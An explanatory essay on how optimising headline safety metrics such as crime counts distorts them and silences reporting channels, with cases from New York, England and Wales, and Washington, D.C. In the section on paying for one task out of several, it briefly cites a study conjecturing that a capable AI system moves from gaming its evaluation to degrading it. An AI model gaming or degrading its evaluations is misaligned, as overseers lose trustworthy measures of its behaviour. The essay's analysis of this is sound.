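# How optimising a headline safety metric distorts it and shuts off the feedback behind it

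## What a headline safety metric is and which channels feed it

A headline safety metric is the single number by which managers, regulators or the public judge whether something is safe. Examples include a factory's injury rate, a city's crime count, a hospital's death rate, and the share of harmful answers an AI model gives in a standard test. Such a number can improve because less harm happens, or because people notice, report or record less of the harm that does happen. The people judged on the number often do much of the recording.

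In July 1971 an American press report described a robber's attack on a 61-year-old man who was getting out of a cab. By the man's account the robber slugged him repeatedly in the face, and he was still wearing a bloodstained bandage when the police officer interviewed him. The officer reported him as uninjured and labelled the crime a simple larceny, which is theft without force. Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, retell the case and explain why the label mattered. The headline number at the time was the Federal Bureau of Investigation's (FBI) Crime Index, a plain sum of seven kinds of crime. It included every robbery, but a larceny counted only if the stolen property was worth $50 or more, and the police did the valuing. An officer who filed a robbery as a $49 larceny therefore lowered the index without reducing the harm to the victim.

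The index stood in for the underlying risk, meaning the true frequency and severity of harm. Nobody observes the underlying risk directly. People learn about it through feedback channels, which are any routes by which information about harm or near-harm reaches people who can act on it, such as worker reports, complaints, audits and system logs. The robbed man used two of these channels, the police and the press. The police wrote down something different from what he told them, and the discrepancy is known only because he also told the press.

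Some feedback comes from near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a dropped tool that lands beside a worker. Near misses reveal the same hazards as accidents do, without the harm. They seldom count towards the headline metric, so an organisation can lose all its near-miss reports without the metric changing.

Headline metrics tend to leave out severity as well. In the Crime Index, a murder counted as much as a $50 theft. Seidman and Couzens considered weighting the crimes by seriousness but thought it too complicated for general use, since people would not agree on the weights. They also doubted that anyone would ignore the index, since one number is more appealing than a list.

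### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each had picked the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He commented that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people start relying on it to control something. He intended this as a humorous throwaway line and claimed only some limited observation behind it, not deeper analysis.

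Goodhart's law is a claim about a relationship between two quantities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the relationship is real to begin with, not a chance pattern in the data. It depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and it can fail when those institutions change.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in a 1976 paper, which a journal later reprinted as Campbell (2011). "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He also predicted damage to the activity behind the number, writing that the indicator would be "the more apt … to distort and corrupt the social processes" under observation.

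Campbell compared voting with the census in Chicago. The vote had elaborate protections and the census had few, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the voting figures. He argued that this was because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. On this account, whether people can trust a number depends more on how it is used than on how carefully it was designed.

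Both kinds of damage appear in Campbell's example from Texarkana, where a school programme paid outside contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring achievement and the teaching got worse. Campbell also describes how the US military in Vietnam introduced the "body count", a tally of enemy dead left on the battlefield, as a conservative and verifiable replacement for casualty estimates that nobody believed. The military then rated units by the tally, which gave commanders a new goal of having bodies to count, and Campbell connects that goal to the massacre at My Lai. He rightly describes his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", since it shows that such damage can happen but gives little indication of how often it does.

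The wording most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart accepts this as a restatement of his concept, but it omits the statistical relationship and Campbell's point that the damage grows as the measure is used more. Read literally, the sentence implies that every target makes for a bad measure, including targets that work tolerably well. In Strathern's own, milder example, the more universities come to expect an upper-second-class degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

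Campbell's version is the most useful of the three for safety metrics because it covers the activity as well as the number, and the feedback channels are part of the activity. Campbell was also probably first. According to the journal's page for his paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he presented a version of it in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. It is less certain that this version contained the famous sentence, but Seidman and Couzens quote him warning in 1969 about "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once officials use such records as public indicators. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits both men with noticing the problem independently,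 Campbell before Goodhart.

### The recording chain

Following one event from its occurrence to the published figure helps show where a count of harmful events goes wrong, which none of these laws does. Seidman and Couzens do this for crime in seven stages. An event occurs that someone could interpret as a crime. A victim or bystander observes it and notifies the police. The police decide whether to treat it as a crime and how to describe it, and a superior sometimes reviews the description. The police then choose an FBI category. The last stage is publication.

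The same recording chain exists wherever organisations count harm: somebody notices the event, reports it, records it, classifies it and publishes the total. If recording and classification go together as one step, and everything in the headline category reaches publication, the chain is a product:

M = H × d × r × c

Here M is the published count and H is the number of true events. Then d is the share of true events that anyone notices, r is the share of noticed events that someone reports, and c is the share of reported events that the organisation records under the headline category. The formula is a simplification because it has no term for false reports and counts every event equally, however severe.

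M can be useful even if the shares are not close to 1. Seidman and Couzens cite a national study from the 1960s indicating that about a third of robberies and two-thirds of burglaries were never reported to the police, so r was roughly 0.67 for robbery and 0.33 for burglary. If such shares stay constant, M rises and falls in proportion to H, and the trend is right even though the level is far too low. Seidman and Couzens thought most shares probably change slowly enough for short-run comparisons within one police department, provided its administrative procedures stay the same. They trusted comparisons between places much less. For certain offences, the official figures for Newark and Jersey City differed by a factor of 17.

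The published count becomes misleading when these shares change. Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur in a year. People notice half of them and report 80% of what they notice, and clerks file every report under the headline category. The published count is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 400. Management then announces a bonus for a lower count. The next year, there are another 1,000 events and people again notice half, but they report only 60% of those, and clerks file 80% of the reports under the headline category. The product of the reporting and filing shares, r × c, falls from 0.80 to 0.48, and the published count falls to 240.

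That is a 40% improvement with H unchanged. Reporting fell by only a quarter, and the share of reports filed under the headline category by only a fifth, but the two reductions multiply. Of the 160 events missing from the count, 100 were not reported and 60 were filed under another heading.

Conversely, more complete recording raises the count. When a reforming police chief changed how Chicago recorded crime, recorded larcenies went from about 10,000 a year to about 30,000. Anyone who fixes how incidents are recorded should expect the headline metric to get worse, and should probably warn people beforehand.

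### Real improvement, metric distortion and channel loss

Someone who sees only the published count cannot tell why it fell. The fall may be a real improvement, meaning that the underlying risk fell. It may also be metric distortion, which is a change in the headline metric without a matching change in the underlying risk. Channel loss occurs when a feedback channel weakens or closes, so that people can no longer see or correct the distortion. It often causes distortion too, because the count is usually compiled from the same reports that warn of harm.

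The table begins from the same first year as the example above and brings the count down to 240 by three separate routes.

| | True events (H) | Noticed (d) | Reported (r) | Filed under headline category (c) | Reports on file | Published count (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 400 | 400 |
| Real improvement | 600 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 240 | 240 |
| Distortion by refiling | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 400 | 240 |
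| Distortion through channel loss | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 240 | 240 |

An auditor can catch the refiling, because all 400 reports still exist and anyone who rereads them will find 160 under the wrong heading. After channel loss, the auditor finds 240 reports, all correctly filed. The files would look the same after a real improvement, so no inspection of the organisation's own records can distinguish channel loss from improvement.

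Channel loss is the worst of the three because it produces a false number and removes the evidence that the number is false. Campbell noticed this in police departments under pressure over the share of crimes they solved. Officers could fail to write down a citizen's complaint, an evasion that is "hard to check, since there is no independent record of the complaints". Someone can correct a miscoded report years later, but an event that nobody reported is mostly lost once the witnesses have moved on or forgotten. The people who might have fixed the hazard also never hear of it, so the risk can rise while the count falls.

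A programme can also lose a feedback channel without any change in its headline metric. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the test. If the programme had dropped the evaluator a month earlier to save money, every score would have stayed the same and the gains would have been accepted as real.

The people in charge may have little wish to reopen a closed channel. Campbell observed in *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (1991, first circulated two decades earlier) that measurements of whether a programme works can also be used to judge its administrators, who understandably fear them. Goodhart adds that authorities often want to show that they have met a target they set. They may hold back when they perceive that the people they regulate are manipulating the result, in which case both sides prefer the lower number.

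### Distortion without dishonesty

Recording a larceny at $49 is sometimes fraud, but it can also be a judgment call, because the officer has to value goods that are gone, relying on an owner who may have reason to exaggerate. Classifying a purse-snatching also took judgment, since the FBI's rules counted it as a robbery only if the thief used more force than he needed to get the purse. Honest officers will disagree about such cases, and if their superiors are anxious about robberies, a slight bias in the doubtful ones is enough to change the total, even if each decision is defensible.

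Routine administration can have the same effect. Seidman and Couzens write that recorded crime can shift substantially, with no change in criminals' behaviour, after a new incident form, revised guidance on particular offences, a centralised system for handling complaints or a change in the training curriculum. They also describe a loop in which a rise in recorded crime alarms the press, worried citizens report more of what they see, and the recorded rate rises again. By the definition above, this loop distorts the metric upward, even though everyone in it is acting in good faith.

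Chance alone will distort a headline safety metric wherever somebody selects on it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that selecting on an imperfect measure always means selecting partly on its errors, whichever measure is used. A regulator that rewards the ten sites with the lowest injury counts will reward some safe sites and some lucky ones. The lucky sites' counts will tend to rise the next year even though nobody there has done anything differently.

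## Predicting how a metric will be distorted before adopting it

Manheim and Garrabrant call the reward for luck regressional Goodhart. It is the simplest of the four ways they describe for a metric to diverge from the goal behind it. The others are extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Each needs a different remedy, so it helps to work out which of them threatens a metric before adopting it.

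### Four ways a metric comes apart from its goal

The remedy for regressional Goodhart is to assume that the top scorers are closer to average than their scores indicate. If luck accounts for half the variance in injury counts between sites, a site with 20 fewer injuries than average probably has a true risk only about 10 injuries below average. The site with the lowest count is still the best choice if luck is the only problem, but judging how safe it is requires a second measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

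Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure on a metric moves it into a range where nobody has checked it. Suppose that among factories with two to eight injuries per hundred workers a year, those with lower rates are safer. A factory that reports zero for three years running is outside that range, and the most likely explanation may be that its workers have stopped reporting injuries. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, which changes the relation between recorded wind and damage. An unusually good number is therefore a reason to inspect. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim advises against unlimited pressure on a fixed metric and recommends outside checks before moving quickly into untested territory.

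Causal Goodhart comes from acting on something that merely accompanied the goal. Well-run factories tend to fill in their safety checklists and also to have few accidents, because good management produces both. A regulator who quietly picks contractors by their checklists will pick fairly safe ones. If the regulator makes completed checklists compulsory, badly run factories will complete them too, and nobody will be able to tell the two kinds of factory apart by their checklists. The remedy is to try the requirement at a few sites first and count the accidents separately. Manheim considers this kind of mistake harder to avoid through caution, because the action itself can change the relationship and the damage may appear only after a long delay. His example is removing crop-eating birds that had also been eating other pests.

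In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the metric to further their own goals, like the police officer who files a robbery as a $49 larceny. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story in which the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a factory that pays workers for every hazard they find and remove gives them a reason to leave tools lying about. One remedy is to hide which metric decides people's reward, but that is hardly possible with a headline metric. The alternatives are to vary the measure unpredictably or to make it harder to distort.

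Researchers still use the four variants as a checklist. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how people test language models, applies them without claiming that all the failures have one cause. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful as a category. This objection is fair for safety metrics, because a bonus can encourage both honest prevention and deliberate hiding, and the taxonomy gives no way to predict how much of each to expect or to decide how strongly to optimise the metric.

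### When more pressure does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how far selection on a metric can go before it stops helping. They treat a score as the sum of the true goal and an error, where higher is better, so an injury count would have its sign reversed. They then ask whether the true goal keeps improving among candidates above a cut-off as that cut-off rises.

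How a metric will be distorted depends on the tail of its error, meaning how often very large errors occur. If both the goal and the error follow a bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare, and the goal keeps improving as the cut-off rises, although the score slowly becomes less informative about the candidates who pass. With a somewhat heavier tail and a goal that has a ceiling, the goal improves for a while and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, where further selection is useless but does no harm. If the errors follow a power law, in which a few are enormous, the goal can improve at first and then get worse, which is called strong Goodhart. In the extreme, the candidates who pass are no better on average than candidates picked at random.

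This happens because almost every extreme score is due to an enormous error. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good candidate to pass the same cut-off, and when errors follow a power law, those that exceed a higher threshold also tend to exceed it by more. So among the candidates who pass, the worse ones tend to score higher.

For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal across all candidates. The smallest safe share is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes very small errors and a goal with a ceiling. When the goal also had a heavy tail, selection became harmful only at much smaller shares, about one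 in four million in one of their examples.

In a small simulation of a system that recommends content, the test underestimated how addictive the content was. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the best test score reached only 986 on that goal. The highest value any candidate reached was 56,539.

Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formal results assume that a metric's errors are unrelated to the goal, which is seldom true of safety reports. A site can hide only harm that has occurred, so the most dangerous sites can have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which very large errors are most common where the goal is worst. Selecting harder on the metric then makes the goal worse without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

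In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allowed goal and error to depend on each other. When both followed bell curves, the goal kept improving under selection, provided it varied more than the error. But in one heavy-tailed case, the goal collapsed faster when the error had a lighter tail. The error's tail is therefore not enough to predict the damage, and anyone assessing a metric also needs to check whether the worst sites have the most flattering errors.

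Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Calling it the default seems too strong, because they infer this from how narrow the conditions for a better outcome are, and some measurements are evidence against it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined reward models, which are AI models trained to predict human approval, and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. The second claim is more convincing, because finding the breaking point would require knowing the true goal. A regulator who can't locate it would do better to tighten a target in steps and check the harm independently at each one.

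### Paying for one task out of several

People change what they do when a bonus is at stake, which the mathematics of tails leaves out because it treats candidates as fixed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employer who can measure only part of a worker's job. One example is a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores in basic skills. A bigger bonus may make the teacher work harder, but it also draws effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, a factory bonus for output can draw effort away from maintenance and near-miss reporting.

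If the measurement is exact, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, from the worker's cost function, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the worker dislikes risk, noisy measurement reduces the best bonus further.

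Suppose an extra hour on the measured task is worth $10 and displaces half an hour of the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is worth $8 an hour, the best bonus is $10 − 0.5 × $8 = $6. If it is worth $20 an hour, the best bonus is zero, no matter how accurately the first task is measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a job in which all effort is interchangeable to the worker and the result is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for the measured part then makes the worker abandon the unmeasured part, so a fixed wage is best.

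A fixed wage works in their model because they assume that people enjoy work up to a limit and will do that much without a bonus. The argument for low bonuses is weaker where people would do nothing without one. The evidence they cite also comes from outside safety. For instance, firms selling electronic components tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure, and to use independent agents elsewhere.

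They also show that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the remaining tasks in another. That is a reason to take incident recording away from a manager whose bonus depends on output.

The worker in this model neglects the unmeasured task but does not interfere with the measurement. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems and conjecture that a sufficiently capable system will move from gaming its evaluation to degrading it, though they offer only a partial formal analysis of that shift. A manager who compiles the site's own injury count can degrade the measurement without exceptional ability.

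### Prevention or suppression

Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that a worker may be able to manipulate the performance measure, and that the best incentives then balance the waste from manipulation against the genuine work they encourage. A simple model of this tradeoff, though not based on data, gives a rough idea of how much of a measured improvement to believe.

A manager receives a bonus b for every event by which the published count falls. The manager can prevent e events, at a cost of kp·e²/2, or suppress s events, at a cost of ks·s²/2. Suppression means keeping events off the count at any point in the recording chain, for example by discouraging reports or filing them under another heading. The squares mean that each further event costs more than the one before, and the constants kp and ks set how expensive prevention and suppression are. The manager's gain is

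b(e + s) − kp·e²/2 − ks·s²/2

It pays to keep preventing events until the next one costs as much as the bonus, which happens at e = b/kp. By the same reasoning, the manager suppresses s = b/ks events. The real share of the fall is therefore

e / (e + s) = ks / (ks + kp)

The bonus cancels out. The table works this through with kp = 4 throughout.

| | Bonus (b) | Prevented (e) | Suppressed (s) | Fall in published count | Real share |
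|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap suppression (ks = 1) | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| Cheap suppression, double bonus | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Costlier suppression (ks = 4) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Very costly suppression (ks = 16) | 40 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 80% |

Doubling the bonus doubles both prevention and suppression. Making suppression harder, for example through audits, raises the share of the reduction that comes from prevention, but it doesn't prevent any more events. It also makes the published result look worse. With a bonus of 40, the manager prevents 10 events either way, but the count falls by 50 when suppression is easy and by only 20 when it is as hard as prevention. A board that judged the two schemes by the headline number would choose the one that hides more events.

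The real share stays constant because both costs rise with the square of effort. If the cost of prevention rose with the cube of e instead, quadrupling the bonus would quadruple suppression but only double prevention, and the real share would fall. The model also treats prevention and suppression as independent choices. If they compete for the same working hours, easy suppression will displace some prevention, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

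More seriously, the example assumes that the manager cares only about money. Suppose the manager also values each prevented event at 40 for its own sake, with costs as in the first row of the table. With no bonus, the manager prevents 10 events and hides none. With a bonus of 40, the manager prevents 20 events but hides 40, so only a third of the fall is real. With a bonus of 80, the manager prevents 30 and hides 80, and the real share drops to 27%. The share of the fall that is real now depends on the size of the bonus.

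If the bonus also weakens the manager's own concern for safety, the manager can end up preventing fewer events. A bonus of 20 that eliminated this concern would leave the manager preventing five events instead of ten. It is therefore worth finding out how much people care about safety before they are offered a bonus. Wang and Huang give their AI agent a similar mixture of internalised goals and rewards, and propose estimating the mixture by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

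### When unreported hazards stay unfixed

This model leaves out the hazards that stay unfixed because nobody reported them.

For example, two sites might each start with 100 hazards and use the number that workers report as their headline metric. Each site fixes half of its reported hazards before the next year's count. At the open site, workers report 80% of hazards. The first count is 80, the site fixes 40, and 60 hazards remain, so the next count is 48. At the quiet site, workers report 30%. The first count is 30, the site fixes 15, and 85 hazards remain, so the next count is 25.5. The quiet site has the better count in both years, even though it has 25 more hazards than the open site after the first year's fixes.

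| | Open site: hazards | Open site: count | Quiet site: hazards | Quiet site: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 30 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 48 | 85 | 25.5 |
| Year 3 | 36 | 28.8 | 72.3 | 21.7 |
| Year 4 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 61.4 | 18.4 |

The counts rank the sites correctly only in the fourth year, when the quiet site has nearly three times as many hazards as the open one.

Even that depends on no new hazards appearing. If ten new ones appear at each site every year, both headline counts eventually settle at 20, because a site must fix ten hazards a year to keep up and it takes 20 reports to get ten fixed. By then the open site has 25 hazards and the quiet one has about 67.

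Comparing changes in the counts works better in this example than comparing the counts themselves, because the open site's count falls by 40% in the first year and the quiet site's by only 15%. But a manager can exploit that comparison too. If reporting at the open site dropped from 80% to 30% after the first year, its second count would be 18, a fall of more than three-quarters, and from then on it would fix hazards at the quiet site's slower rate.

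The example treats all hazards as equally serious and assumes that both sites fix the same share of what workers report. A site overwhelmed by trivial reports might fix a smaller share, and inspectors who find hazards themselves would narrow the gap between the sites. The ranking is most likely to mislead where worker reports are the main way of finding hazards.

### Questions to ask of a proposed metric

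Manheim writes that people still often ignore the well-recognised problem of choosing metrics that correspond to the goal. The models above suggest some questions to settle before adopting a safety metric.

- Who records the events, and does that person's pay, promotion or budget depend on the total? If so, it is worth finding out what it would take to give the recording to someone else.
- What is the cheapest way to improve this number without preventing any harm? The people whose results it will decide probably know. If their answer is much cheaper than prevention, raise the cost of that route before raising the bonus.
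- Which necessary work does the number leave out? Where that work is essential and nobody can measure it, a small bonus or none at all is probably best.
- Over what range has anyone compared the number with actual harm? Agree beforehand that a result better than anything in that range will trigger an inspection.
- Does whatever people will do to improve the number also reduce harm, or does it only tend to accompany low harm? A trial at a few sites is the best way to find out.
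- How wrong could the number be at the most dangerous site? A small average error is little comfort if the largest errors occur there.
- Do people use the same reports to find and fix hazards? If they do, a target for fewer reports puts the repairs at risk, and it may be better to set the target on how many reported hazards the site fixes.

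## How crime figures are distorted and how independent review is lost

CompStat is a management system in which police commanders answer to their chiefs at regular meetings for the crime recorded in their areas. The New York City Police Department introduced it in 1994, and many other departments copied it. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General (2026), in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, lists its principles as accurate and timely intelligence, rapid deployment, effective tactics, and follow-up that holds commanders accountable. A commander may have to explain a rise in robberies in front of colleagues, and the officers who take and classify the robbery reports work for that commander.

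### New York's surveys and audits

CompStat gives commanders a reason to prevent crime, but also to record less of it. The criminologists John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired officers about this. In their 2008 survey of retired captains and higher-ranking officers, more than 100 of the nearly 500 respondents said that pressure for lower crime figures had led some commanders to manipulate them. Nearly 2,000 retired officers of all ranks answered a second survey in 2012, and more than half of those who had retired since 2002 said they personally knew of manipulated crime reports.

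These surveys are good evidence that many officers knew of the practice, but they can't show how many crimes it hid. Officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and several respondents could have had the same incident in mind.

The department answered that its auditors regularly reread samples of crime reports and found errors in only about 1.5% of them. In 2011 the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, asked a group of former federal prosecutors to examine the matter. Their Crime Reporting Review Committee reported in 2013 that the audits had real strengths. It also found that patterns in the misclassified reports lent some support to the retired officers' accounts, and that the errors could appreciably affect certain crime rates. Because the auditors mostly reread existing reports, they would have missed complaints that officers had refused to take.

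Errors in 1.5% of reports could turn a slight annual rise into a slight fall if they were new that year and all lowered the count. They could not produce New York's long decline, in which most kinds of serious crime fell by well over half in two decades. In *The City That Became Safe*, the criminologist Franklin Zimring checked that decline against health department counts of homicide and insurers' records of car theft, and found it was real. The retired officers and the department may therefore both have been largely right.

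### The 2014 audit of England and Wales

An audit can find crimes that officers never recorded if it starts from the public's calls. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police in England and Wales, carried out such an audit in 2014 and published it as *Crime-recording: making the victim count*. Its auditors took about 10,000 reports of crime the public had made to the 43 police forces. For each report, they decided whether the national rules required a crime record and, if so, checked whether one existed.

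They estimated that 19% of the crimes people reported, or more than 800,000 a year, were missing from the records. The share was about a third for violent offences and about a quarter for sexual offences. When forces did record a crime, they chose the correct category 96% of the time.

Police forces recorded 81% of reported crimes and classified 96% of those correctly, so about 78% of reported crimes were both recorded and correctly classified (0.81 × 0.96). Most of the loss came from crimes that were never recorded. Someone who audited only the crime records would have seen the 96% and concluded that the system worked well.

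Police could also remove a crime after recording it by deciding that no crime had taken place. The inspectors examined 3,246 such decisions and found 664 of them wrong. The wrongly cancelled crimes included more than 200 rapes.

The evidence on motive is harder to interpret. In one survey, 39% of the roughly 8,600 police staff who said they made recording decisions reported that performance targets or other pressures were distorting those decisions. But inspectors who visited the forces found little firm evidence of undue pressure, and blamed much of the under-recording on poor knowledge of the rules and weak supervision.

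These findings conflict less than they seem to. The survey may overstate pressure, because staff who felt it may have been keener to respond and "other pressures" can include a heavy workload. But inspectors could easily miss pressure, because a superior who wants fewer burglaries recorded rarely needs to put that in writing. The 39% is probably best read as a sign that pressure was common, but it doesn't show how many of the missing crimes were due to pressure and how many to carelessness.

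In January 2014, after a London constable told a parliamentary committee about under-recording, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label from police-recorded crime. Recording has since improved considerably. In a 2024 review, the authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, cited an estimate that forces were recording about 92% of reported crimes. It had still not restored the label to the police figures as a whole.

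If people had reported the same number of crimes throughout, that improvement would have raised the recorded total by about 14%. British statisticians therefore rely more on a household survey to track trends in the crimes it covers.

### Washington's missing review unit

Washington, D.C. shows what can happen when a police department uses CompStat without independent review of its reports. The Metropolitan Police Department began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002, when it also had a Staff Review Unit. The unit's examiners checked whether the category on each report matched the officer's account of events. They worked outside the patrol hierarchy, could return reports for correction, and had the final say in classification disputes.

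The department disbanded the unit around 2013, while switching to a new records system and changing who handled reporting. No other unit took over the work, and the remaining reviewers concentrated on meeting federal reporting requirements. Checking classifications fell to district commanders and their supervisors, who were themselves judged on the results. The Inspector General doesn't claim that anyone closed the unit to hide crime.

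Other safeguards were missing. Authorised users could change the offence on an approved report without getting a second approval or notifying the officer who wrote it. The software logged these edits, but nobody had the job of reading the logs. Staff had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously. The department's risk managers had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting, and its written orders still referred disputes to the unit it had disbanded.

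Supervisors also had to spend time on basic omissions. The Inspector General's staff looked at 107 reports that supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025, and 66 of them had a blank or inadequate narrative or lacked other required information. The software had let officers submit them anyway.

People noticed mistakes mainly by chance. In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under one number because he or she believed they were about the same event. The dispatcher asked for clarification, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries. Staff said such cases were uncommon, but without systematic checks they had no good way of knowing.

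The department could lower its public crime figures by refiling offences as lesser ones. Its daily crime report covers nine categories of offence, including burglary, robbery and assault with a dangerous weapon, but leaves out lesser offences such as unlawful entry and "taking property without right". According to court records described by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, a captain emailed his officers in March 2019 asking them to relabel minor thefts as taking property without right. Another police official acknowledged that the purpose was to keep the thefts out of the daily report. An officer complained to internal affairs, which opened an investigation that year.

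### One set of interviews, two accounts

Pressure over the figures seems to have grown under Pamela Smith, who led the department from 2023 until she resigned in December 2025. The public learned in July 2025 that the department had suspended a district commander, Michael Pulliam, over allegations that he had changed crime statistics. The following month President Trump took temporary control of the department, claiming that violent crime was rising and the police figures were false. A committee of the House of Representatives then interviewed Pulliam and the seven serving district commanders.

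The committee's Republicans and Democrats published opposite accounts of these eight interviews within a week of each other. House Oversight Committee Majority Staff (2025), in *Leadership Breakdown*, concluded that Smith had pressed commanders to lower the published numbers by any means necessary. Commanders described crime briefings twice a week in person and three more times by video, where she berated commanders whose figures had risen. The briefings had been weekly under earlier chiefs. Smith also expected to hear about offences that would affect the public figures before officers entered them in the system.

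One commander recalled reporting an assault with a dangerous weapon after a shooting in which nobody was hit. An executive assistant chief sent back word that the shooting was "endangerment with a firearm", a newer offence that the daily report leaves out, and the commander filed it that way.

In *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks*, House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff (2025) replied that all eight commanders had described a real fall in crime and that commanders had denied any order to manipulate the data. Both reports draw on some of the same people, whom the committee identified only by letter.

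| Commander | In the majority's report | In the minority's report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Felt constant pressure to use offences left out of the public figures | Had seen for themselves that crime was far below its 2023 level |
| B | Had seen burglaries filed as unlawful entry and theft | Would lose officers to other districts by hiding crime |
| D | Said commanders feared a transfer if their numbers rose | Had not felt pressure to downgrade offences |

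Most of these claims can be true at once. Crime can fall in a district while its commander is under pressure to make the fall look bigger, and a chief can frighten people without telling them to change anything.

Commander B's point about resources is the best argument that manipulation was not widespread. A district that hides its burglaries may lose the officers it needs to prevent them. But it would lose them gradually, whereas a commander with bad numbers had to face Smith within days, so the need for officers probably did not always outweigh the fear of a briefing.

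Commander A reported pressure to downgrade offences, while Commanders D and F denied it. Their experiences may have differed because they ran different districts. The Democratic staff complain that the Republicans withheld the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check which side's extracts were more representative.

### Misclassified reports and disputed motives

The US Attorney for Washington, Jeanine Pirro, also investigated. Her staff reviewed almost 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. As quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*, she said that a "significant number" of the reports were misclassified and made crime appear lower than it was. She brought no charges because, in her view, the conduct was not a crime.

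The phrase "significant number" is too vague to correct a statistic with. The Democratic staff cite figures from a leaked draft of her office's findings. The draft identified only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon, and ten cases of aggravated assault that should have been classified that way. If those figures are right, the kind of refiling that the majority staff emphasised most was rare among the reports her office examined.

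The police department's own investigation ended in spring 2026. Its unpublished 554-page report linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data, according to The Washington Times (2026). Thirteen senior officers faced possible dismissal. One captain had downgraded 360 thefts to taking property without right, and he admitted labelling crimes as less serious because of "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff". Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences and said he did so for accuracy.

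Pulliam's explanation can't be dismissed without rereading the 157 reports, because the right category for a crime can change as police learn more about the case. In *Multiple D.C. police leaders face firing, some tied to crime stats probe*, Gathright and Davies report a similar argument from a lawyer for one of the accused captains, who said the investigation included managers who had only corrected mistakes. Honest corrections should include upgrades as well as downgrades, so it would help to know how many reports each manager upgraded.

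The news outlet NOTUS reported in *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* that the investigators did not conclude that Smith herself had told officers to misfile crimes. She has denied several times that she manipulated statistics. In late July 2026, Newsday reported that 11 of the 13 officers were still on leave and two had left the department. The disciplinary process can take years, so the city may not have a settled account of who did what anytime soon.

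### What the Inspector General did not test

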